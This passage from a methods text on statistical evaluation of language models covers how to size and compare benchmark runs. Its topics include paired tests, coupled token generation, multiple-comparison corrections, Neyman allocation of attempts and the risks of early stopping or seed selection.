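Wang's results are compatible with the finding of Zhou and colleagues that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. That figure is for one model's population score, where all the variation in problem difficulty counts as data noise. In a paired comparison, much of that variation cancels while the prediction noise of the two models adds up, so repetition can remove a larger share of the noise.

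For two models with equal amounts of each kind of noise and a correlation of $r$ between their solve rates, unlimited repetition divides the variance of the difference by

$$1 + \frac{E[p(1-p)]}{(1-r)\,\text{Var}(p)}.$$

At r = 0 this is the same as for a single score. The table shows how much the interval narrows as a result, using the median single-model figures from Zhou and colleagues' programming problems and from the 64-run AIME data.

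| Correlation | Narrowing, programming problems | Narrowing, AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as a single score) | 14% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 36% |
| 0.8 | 39% | 54% |
| 0.9 | 52% | 65% |

Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, 0.3, which accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, while the total noise stayed about the same.

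More attempts per problem can't make up for having too few problems. Zhou and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare neighbouring models on their leaderboard, and they couldn't distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 pairs after five attempts at each of 99 problems. They also estimate that their design couldn't reliably detect a difference of less than about five points between two prompts given to the same model.

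### How reruns create false significance

An evaluator can make almost any difference look significant by counting repeated attempts as new problems. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses McNemar's test to explain this error. The test ignores the problems on which two models agree. It compares the number that only model A solved with the number that only model B solved, and calculates how often fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven.

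Suppose A solves three problems that B misses, B solves one that A misses, and both models repeat their answers exactly in every run. Rerunning the exam adds no information, but the pooled counts grow:

| Runs | Only A right | Only B right | p-value if every attempt counts as a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 64 | 192 | 64 | below one in a trillion |

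Kübler and colleagues propose averaging the attempts at each problem first and then using a sign-flip test. In this example, this test's p-value stays at 0.63 however many runs there are. A's two-problem lead on these 30 problems is real, but it is not the strong evidence about other problems that the pooled p-value suggests.

Real models vary between attempts, so the error is less extreme, but it still grows with N. Balunović and colleagues calculate MathArena's rank ranges with a permutation test that pairs one answer from each model to the same problem. If the test treats the four attempts at a problem as four separate pairs, the ranges are reasonable for the fixed exam but too narrow for new problems.

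*LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, has three versions of each of its 40 tasks, and its permutation tests keep each task's versions together. In one comparison of two control systems, the first alone solved eight versions and the second alone solved one. Treating these nine results as independent gives a p-value of 0.04. But the nine versions could come from as few as three tasks, in which case a sign-flip test by task can't give a p-value below 0.25.

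### Sharing random numbers between models

On a fixed exam, all the noise comes from the models' random draws. An evaluator can cancel some of it by giving both models the same draws, a method called coupled generation. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) implements this with a standard sampling method that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. Drawing the random numbers from the Gumbel distribution ensures that each token is picked with exactly its original probability.

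Both models use the same random numbers at each step, so they tend to pick the same token when their probabilities are similar. This doesn't change either model's solve rates or the expected difference between them. But the models tend to succeed or fail on the same attempts, which reduces the variance of the difference by twice the covariance between their results.

When Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on multiple-choice computer science questions, coupling gave the same precision with 40% fewer samples. For very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version, it needed up to 75% fewer. If these savings carried over to AIME, the 79 attempts needed to detect a difference of one problem would fall to about 48, or to as few as about 20 for very similar models.

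The benefit of sharing random numbers probably won't carry over in full to reasoning models. In the multiple-choice experiment, the models answered with a single letter, but a reasoning model may write 10,000 tokens. Even if two models picked the same token 99.9% of the time, they would have only a 37% chance of still agreeing after 1,000 tokens and almost none after 10,000. Once the texts differ, the same random numbers apply to different choices. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that, for AI agents, sharing the noise exactly doesn't preserve the benefit after this happens. Some of the benefit could survive on AIME if an early shared choice of approach often decides the result, but these experiments don't test that.

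Coupling requires both models to use the same token vocabulary. The evaluator also needs access to their next-token probabilities, which rules out most comparisons through a commercial service. When the models are very different, their results are hardly correlated and coupling does not reduce the number of attempts needed. The method suits a developer comparing two versions of one model.

The sampling method also matters. A common alternative lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows that a small shift in probability early in the list moves the boundaries of the tokens after it, so two similar models pick the same token less often than they could.

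The evaluator should share random numbers between models but not between problems. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) ran a model with one seed for all the questions in a run, and the mix of answer letters varied between runs 11.8 times as much as expected by chance. The number of right answers didn't vary more than expected, but the formula for s assumes independent problems, and a separate seed for each problem and attempt guarantees that independence. The evaluator then has to calculate the standard error from the differences between the models' matched attempts, because the formula at the start of this section assumes independent models and would miss the reduction in error from sharing random numbers.

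### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Checking whether two models' 95% intervals overlap, as readers often do, is too strict a test for a difference between their scores. If both scores have the same standard error, the intervals separate only when the scores are 3.92 standard errors apart (2 × 1.96). If the errors are independent, a difference is already significant at 2.77 standard errors (1.96 × √2). Waiting for two fixed-exam intervals to separate therefore takes twice as many attempts. For a one-problem difference, that is 77 attempts per problem instead of 39.

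*Contrasting Diversity Values*, a simulation study from ecology, found that when two populations had the same mean, their 95% intervals overlapped in 99.5% of cases. Treating non-overlap as a significant difference therefore gave a false-positive rate of about 0.5% instead of 5%. Intervals at the 84% level came closest to a 5% rate.

The mismatch is worse for population intervals because each one includes the difficulty the models share. For two evenly spread models with a correlation of 0.9 and 79 attempts per problem, the intervals would stop overlapping only at a difference of about 21 points, while a paired test needs 5.2. No single adjusted confidence level can fix this, because the right level depends on how similar the models are.

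### The cost of comparing many models

Every additional comparison is another chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and tested all six pairs at the 5% level. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. The rate would have been 26% if the tests had been independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

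The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, and brought the rate down to 4%. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Of the 15 pairs, 5 differed significantly without the correction and 3 with it. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* applies the correction to its AIME comparisons.

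A stricter threshold requires more attempts. The next table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting a one-problem difference between any given pair of models on a fixed 30-problem exam, with s = 7.45 for every model.

| Models | Pairs | Attempts per problem for each model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 79 |
| 6 | 15 | 143 |
| 20 | 190 | 202 |

Holm's method, which *LEAF* uses, is slightly less conservative than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences.

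An evaluator can save more by testing fewer pairs. A paper that introduces one method and compares it with five baselines needs five tests, rather than the fifteen needed to compare every pair, provided the authors choose them before seeing the scores. For a full leaderboard, Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether the models differ at all, with a method that accounts for the difficulty of each question. On the MMLU-Pro data, this method gave a p-value of 0.0005, compared with 0.013 for a test that ignored which question each answer belonged to.

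## Spending a limited budget of attempts

Comparing every pair of 20 models at the strictest standard above takes 202 attempts per problem for each model, or about 121,000 answers on a 30-problem exam. An evaluator with a smaller budget has to decide whether to use it on more attempts or more problems, and whether every problem needs the same number of attempts.

### More attempts or more problems

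If new problems took no effort to obtain, the best way to estimate the population score would be to attempt as many as possible, once each. For a model with evenly spread solve rates, one attempt at each of 960 problems gives a standard error of 1.6 points, while 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, also 960 in total, gives 5.4 points.

In practice problems do cost something. Let $c_p$ be the cost of obtaining one problem and $c_g$ the cost of one attempt. A budget $B$ then pays for $M = B/(c_p + Nc_g)$ problems. Putting this into the formula for the variance of avg@N gives

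$$\text{Var}(\text{avg@}N) = \frac{1}{B}\left(c_p\text{Var}(p) + c_gE[p(1-p)] + Nc_g\text{Var}(p) + \frac{c_pE[p(1-p)]}{N}\right).$$

Only the last two terms depend on N. One grows with N and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal:

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{E[p(1-p)]\,c_p}{\text{Var}(p)\,c_g}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues derive this rule for programming problems, where their ratio of prediction noise to data noise is 0.28. Zhu and colleagues' AIME runs imply a ratio of about 0.73, which makes the best N 3 if a problem costs as much as 10 attempts, 9 if it costs as much as 100, and 27 if it costs as much as 1,000. The table shows how much a different N widens the interval for the population score on the same budget.

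| Attempts per problem | Problem costs 10 attempts | Problem costs 100 attempts | Problem costs 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% wider | 22% wider | 28% wider |
| 4 | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| 16 | 30% | 1% | 0% |
| 64 | 115% | 19% | 1% |

A rough guess at the costs is enough, because the interval's width changes slowly around the best N. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about their own design of five attempts, which is ideal if a problem costs 88 times as much as an attempt. If problems cost ten times more, the interval is only 1.3% wider than it could be, and if they cost ten times less, it is 9% wider. They also calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile once a problem costs more than about 3.5 attempts, which is where $N^*$ passes 1. But attempts come in whole numbers, and a second attempt at every problem is worthwhile only above about 7.

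New competition math problems are hard to get, and sometimes impossible. AIME, HMMT, BrUMO and CMIMC together supply about 130 short-answer problems a year. Someone who writes more has to check each answer, match the difficulty of the real exams and make sure that nothing similar is already online, which even the AIME's own problem-setters didn't always manage. New problems also lose value quickly, since a published problem can end up in the next model's training data. An evaluator who wants to report a score on this year's AIME is limited to its 30 problems and can only add attempts, even though extra attempts can't reduce the data noise.

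An evaluator could also use spare attempts to vary the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) divides a budget between questions, prompts and repetitions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance and the prompt variables for only 2.7%, so the recommended plan used all 200 available questions before adding new prompts. That order makes sense for AIME too, if the evaluator wants a score that doesn't depend on one wording.

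### A thousand answers per benchmark

Some evaluators fix the total number of answers instead of the number of attempts per problem. In *SHAPE*, a paper on a training method, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) aim for about 1,000 answers on each benchmark "for low-variance estimation". The next table shows what this achieves for a model with evenly spread solve rates.

| Benchmark | Problems × attempts | Answers | 95% margin, fixed-exam score | 95% margin, population score |
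|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 or 2025 | 30 × 32 | 960 | ±2.6 | ±10.6 |
| AMC'23 | 40 × 32 | 1,280 | ±2.2 | ±9.2 |
| MinervaMATH | 272 × 4 | 1,088 | ±2.4 | ±4.2 |
| MATH-500 | 500 × 2 | 1,000 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 |

The rule works as intended for the fixed-exam score, where the margins are nearly equal across the benchmarks. But the margins for the population score differ by a factor of three because the benchmarks have very different numbers of problems.

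Ai and colleagues compare their method with a standard one on three base models and two AIME exams, and report gains of 1.3 to 7.0 points. With a single-run standard deviation of 5.7 points and 32 attempts per problem, a difference of 2.8 points is significant on a fixed exam, and three of the six gains pass that threshold. Only the largest gain exceeds the roughly 5.9 points needed to support a claim about new problems. That threshold assumes that the two models' solve rates are evenly spread and have a correlation as high as 0.9.

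They also average the five benchmarks with equal weight. If solve rates were evenly spread on every benchmark and the average were used to estimate performance on new problems, about 91% of its variance would come from the 100 problems in the two AIME exams and AMC'23. Moving attempts from MATH-500 to AIME would hardly change this.

### Adding earlier exams

The easiest way to add problems is to use exams from earlier years. The table compares splitting roughly the same number of answers across one, two or three AIME exams, again assuming evenly spread solve rates.

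| Exams | Problems × attempts | Answers | 95% margin, population score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 30 × 32 | 960 | ±10.6 |
| Two years | 60 × 16 | 960 | ±7.7 |
| Three years | 90 × 11 | 990 | ±6.5 |

The gain requires no extra attempts. A single run of three exams, with 90 answers in total, estimates this model's population score as precisely as unlimited attempts at one exam. With the noise ratio from the real AIME runs, a single run of two exams would be enough.

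Adding an older exam can make the estimate worse if that exam is contaminated. If training data inflates the score on the older exam by 15 points, the middle of the range that Balunović and colleagues found for AIME 2024, the two-year average is 7.5 points too high, which is worse than the error it was supposed to reduce. In the table's example, adding a second exam lowers the typical total error only if contamination inflates the score on that exam by less than about 7 points.

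Using other competitions from the same season avoids most of this problem but changes what the score means. An average over AIME, HMMT and BrUMO measures performance on a mix of three contests, and adding CMIMC would have sharply lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average. Inflation does less harm to a comparison between two models if it affects both equally. An evaluator can check for problems by reporting each exam's score next to the combined one.

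### Giving uncertain problems more attempts

Attempts at a problem that the model always solves reveal nothing new. If problem $i$ gets $n_i$ attempts and every problem counts equally in the score, the variance from prediction noise is

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}.$$

For a fixed total, this is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$, a rule called Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Compared with equal attempts, the variance falls to

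$$\frac{\left(\sum\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}\right)^2}{M\sum p_i(1-p_i)}$$

of its former value, if fractions of an attempt are possible.

Suppose a model always solves 20 of 30 problems and solves the other 10 half the time. The variances add up to 2.5 and their square roots to 5, so the ratio is 25/75 and the variance of the score falls to a third. With a budget of 480 attempts, the evaluator would use one attempt on each of the 20 problems the model always solves and 46 on each of the others. The standard error of the fixed-exam score would be 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 if every problem got 16 attempts.

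Averaging within each problem before averaging across problems is essential here. The true score in this example is 83.3%, but pooling all 480 answers would give about 52%, because 460 of them come from the uncertain problems.

The gain depends on how much the problems differ. If solve rates are evenly spread, the variance falls by only about 7%, because most problems are uncertain enough to need a fair number of attempts. Under Wang's U-shaped curve, the variance falls by 19% for a model that averages 50% and by 62% for one that averages 90%.

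These figures assume that the evaluator knows the solve rates. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations should rest on a theory of capability, proposes estimating the solve rates from a first round of attempts and then using the formula to divide the remaining budget. If the first attempts at a problem all succeed or all fail, its estimated variance is zero and it gets no more attempts. But a model that solves a problem 90% of the time gets four out of four right 66% of the time, and the evaluator would then record a solve rate of 100% and never correct it.

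Giving many more attempts to problems with mixed early results also biases the score if the evaluator averages all the attempts at each problem. A problem with a 90% solve rate then gets an average estimate of 96.6%. Estimates for problems with a 10% solve rate are too low by the same amount, so the errors may cancel for a middling model but add up for a strong one.

Simple adjustments can keep the estimated variance above zero. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), a paper on auditing model outputs by hand, adds half a success and half a failure to each problem's pilot results. A problem with four right answers out of four then has an estimated success rate of 90% and gets 60% as many extra attempts as one with two right out of four. This makes the allocation safer but doesn't remove the bias.

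Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs*, deal with both problems. They first run a pilot with the same number of attempts at every problem, and use the results from the whole exam to estimate how uncertain each problem is. Every problem then gets at least one fresh attempt, with more for the uncertain ones. They score the pilot and the fresh attempts separately, then combine the two scores with a weight chosen before the evaluation starts. Each score is unbiased, so the combination is too. For 30 problems and an average of 32 attempts each, the pilot takes 10 attempts per problem and its score has a weight of 0.29.

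The test used 1,024 answers from six Qwen models to each of 1,418 problems and treated the observed solve rates as the true rates. The table gives the average variance over 107 combinations of model and benchmark, as a percentage of the variance when every problem gets the same number of attempts.

| Average attempts per problem | Raw pilot estimates | Method of Shen and colleagues | Solve rates known |
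|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 94.3% | 87.2% | 40.7% |
| 16 | 92.6% | 80.1% | 39.9% |
| 32 | 91.9% | 73.0% | 39.5% |
| 64 | 91.5% | 66.4% | 39.3% |

Raw pilot estimates helped little, even though Shen and colleagues chose the best pilot size in hindsight. Most of the improvement came from avoiding zero variances. A simpler method that does only that, also tuned in hindsight, reached 89.6% with 8 attempts and 67.0% with 64.

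On AIME 2024 the gain was smaller than average. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with 32 attempts per problem, the variance fell by 16%, which narrows the 95% margin from ±1.85 points to about ±1.70. Six more attempts at every problem would narrow it by the same amount. The method also has drawbacks, since the uncertain problems tended to need more computation and the second stage has to wait for the pilot. Shen and colleagues found a clear overall benefit only with 16 or more attempts per problem.

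Uneven allocation is therefore worth the effort for someone who repeatedly measures fixed-exam scores to within a point or two. It makes almost no difference to a population score, because prediction noise is already the smaller part of the error after a few attempts.

### Stopping at a set precision

The UK AI Security Institute's optstop program stops once the interval around a score is narrow enough. It regularly updates a statistical model in which each question has its own solve rate and the rates share a common distribution, and it checks the width of a 97% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. A second threshold lets it drop individual questions whose solve rates are already clear. If the estimated score is below 1%, the program multiplies the interval's width by five before checking it, because a rare success may not have happened yet.

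Pilditch ran all nine validation tests (about 200 questions with 10 attempts each) to the end and recorded where the program would have stopped with a target width of five points. The savings of 57% to 97% include tests with graded scores for writing, which carry more information than right-or-wrong answers. In the three tests with right-or-wrong answers, like those on AIME, the program would have saved 59% to 84%. GPT-4o, which scored about 50% on GPQA Diamond, needed 815 of the 1,980 planned answers.

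The percentage of attempts saved depends as much on how many were planned as on the stopping rule. By the formula for the fixed-exam score, a model with a single-run standard deviation of 5.7 points on a 30-problem exam needs about 750 answers, or 25 attempts per problem, for a 97% interval five points wide. The GPQA test used a similar total, 815 answers, but over 198 questions that is an average of about four attempts each, well below the planned 10. On the 30-problem exam, an evaluator who had planned 10 attempts per problem would save nothing. One who had planned 64 would save about 60%, but could have learned from a pilot that fewer were enough. Pilditch also cautions that evaluations with fewer questions or attempts leave less room for stopping early.

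It is also unclear what the interval covers. Pilditch says it covers the population's success rate, but the paper's formula averages the solve rates of the questions on the test, which leaves out data noise. The program can therefore reach its target width on a small exam while the population score remains very uncertain.

Pilditch's own simulations support this reading. With 20 to 100 questions and 10 attempts at each, 94% intervals contained the true population rate only about 80% of the time. Data noise and prediction noise were equal in that design, so an interval that included only prediction noise would be too narrow by a factor of √2 and would contain the population rate 82% of the time, which nearly matches the simulations. Pilditch instead attributes the shortfall to the limited sample size.

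### Stopping when a difference looks significant

A stopping rule like optstop's depends on how much the attempts differ, and hardly at all on whether the score is good or bad. Stopping as soon as one model appears significantly better is much riskier, because the end of the experiment then depends on the result.

Suppose two models are equally good on a fixed exam. An evaluator tests the difference at the 5% level after every run and stops at the first significant result.

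| Maximum number of runs | Chance of declaring a false winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

With no maximum number of attempts, the evaluator would be certain to find a winner eventually, even if the models were tied. Comparing more models makes this problem worse. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) reports a test in which six tied models were ranked 200 times as results came in. Ordinary methods with a stated error rate of 5% gave a false ranking at some point in 30% to 51% of the trials, while a method designed for continuous checking did so in 1.6%.

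Early stopping also exaggerates real differences. If both models have a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the difference after two runs must be at least 11 points to be significant. An evaluator who stops at that point because the result is significant will publish a gap of at least 11 points, even if the true gap is three.

The simplest protection is to choose N in advance and test once. An evaluator who wants to be able to stop early can plan a few checks and divide the 5% threshold among them. With three checks, each test uses a threshold of 1.7%, and an 80% chance of detecting a one-problem difference at the last check requires 62 attempts instead of 46. If the difference is larger, the evaluator can often stop at the first or second check.

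*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets evaluators check the results after every full run of a fixed benchmark. The method works like a series of bets that model A is better than model B. The bettor starts with one unit of money, and the size of each bet depends only on earlier runs. If A is not better, the bettor's money can't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is valid evidence at the 5% level whenever it happens. Comparing several pairs of models requires a higher amount.

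On GSM8K, a set of more than 1,000 grade-school problems, the method settled 41 of 45 comparisons among ten models after two runs. A run of AIME's 30 problems provides far less evidence, so separating closely matched models would take many more runs. Gao and colleagues guarantee the result only for the benchmark's own problems and for independent runs. Runs that share a cache may not be independent, even if their seeds differ.

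### Lower temperatures and fixed seeds

Lowering the temperature makes scores steadier without any extra attempts, but it can make them worse estimates. In Miller's true-or-false example with solve rates spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, switching to temperature 0 turns every solve rate into 0 or 1 and raises their variance from 1/27 to 3/16. On a test with 30 questions, this has the following effects:

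| | Temperature 1, 16 attempts | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over all such questions | 66.7% | 75% |
| Standard error on the same 30 questions | 2.0 points | 0 |
| Standard error for new questions | 4.0 points | 7.9 points |

As an estimate of how the model does at temperature 1, the score at temperature 0 is 8.3 points too high on average and varies about twice as much with the choice of questions. Repeated runs would not reveal either problem, because the score at temperature 0 never changes. Miller accepts a lower temperature only when the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature.

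For tests that the model answers with a single token, Miller recommends reading the probability of the right answer directly from the model. This gives the exact solve rate and removes all the prediction noise without changing the temperature. This method doesn't work for a reasoning model on AIME, where the probability of the final answer depends on the thousands of tokens before it.

Fixing one seed makes a score repeatable but leaves it with the full error of a single run. In the 16-seed experiment by Zhu and colleagues, scores varied widely from seed to seed.

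A developer who fixes the seed may also be tempted to choose a favourable one. For a model whose score has a standard deviation of 5.7 points, publishing the best score from five seeds overstates the result by about 6.6 points on average.

An evaluation can be reproducible even when every attempt uses a different seed. Shen and colleagues derived a separate seed for each of their 8.7 million answers from one master seed. Anyone with the same software and hardware can try to repeat the evaluation, and the attempts still vary as much as independent draws.
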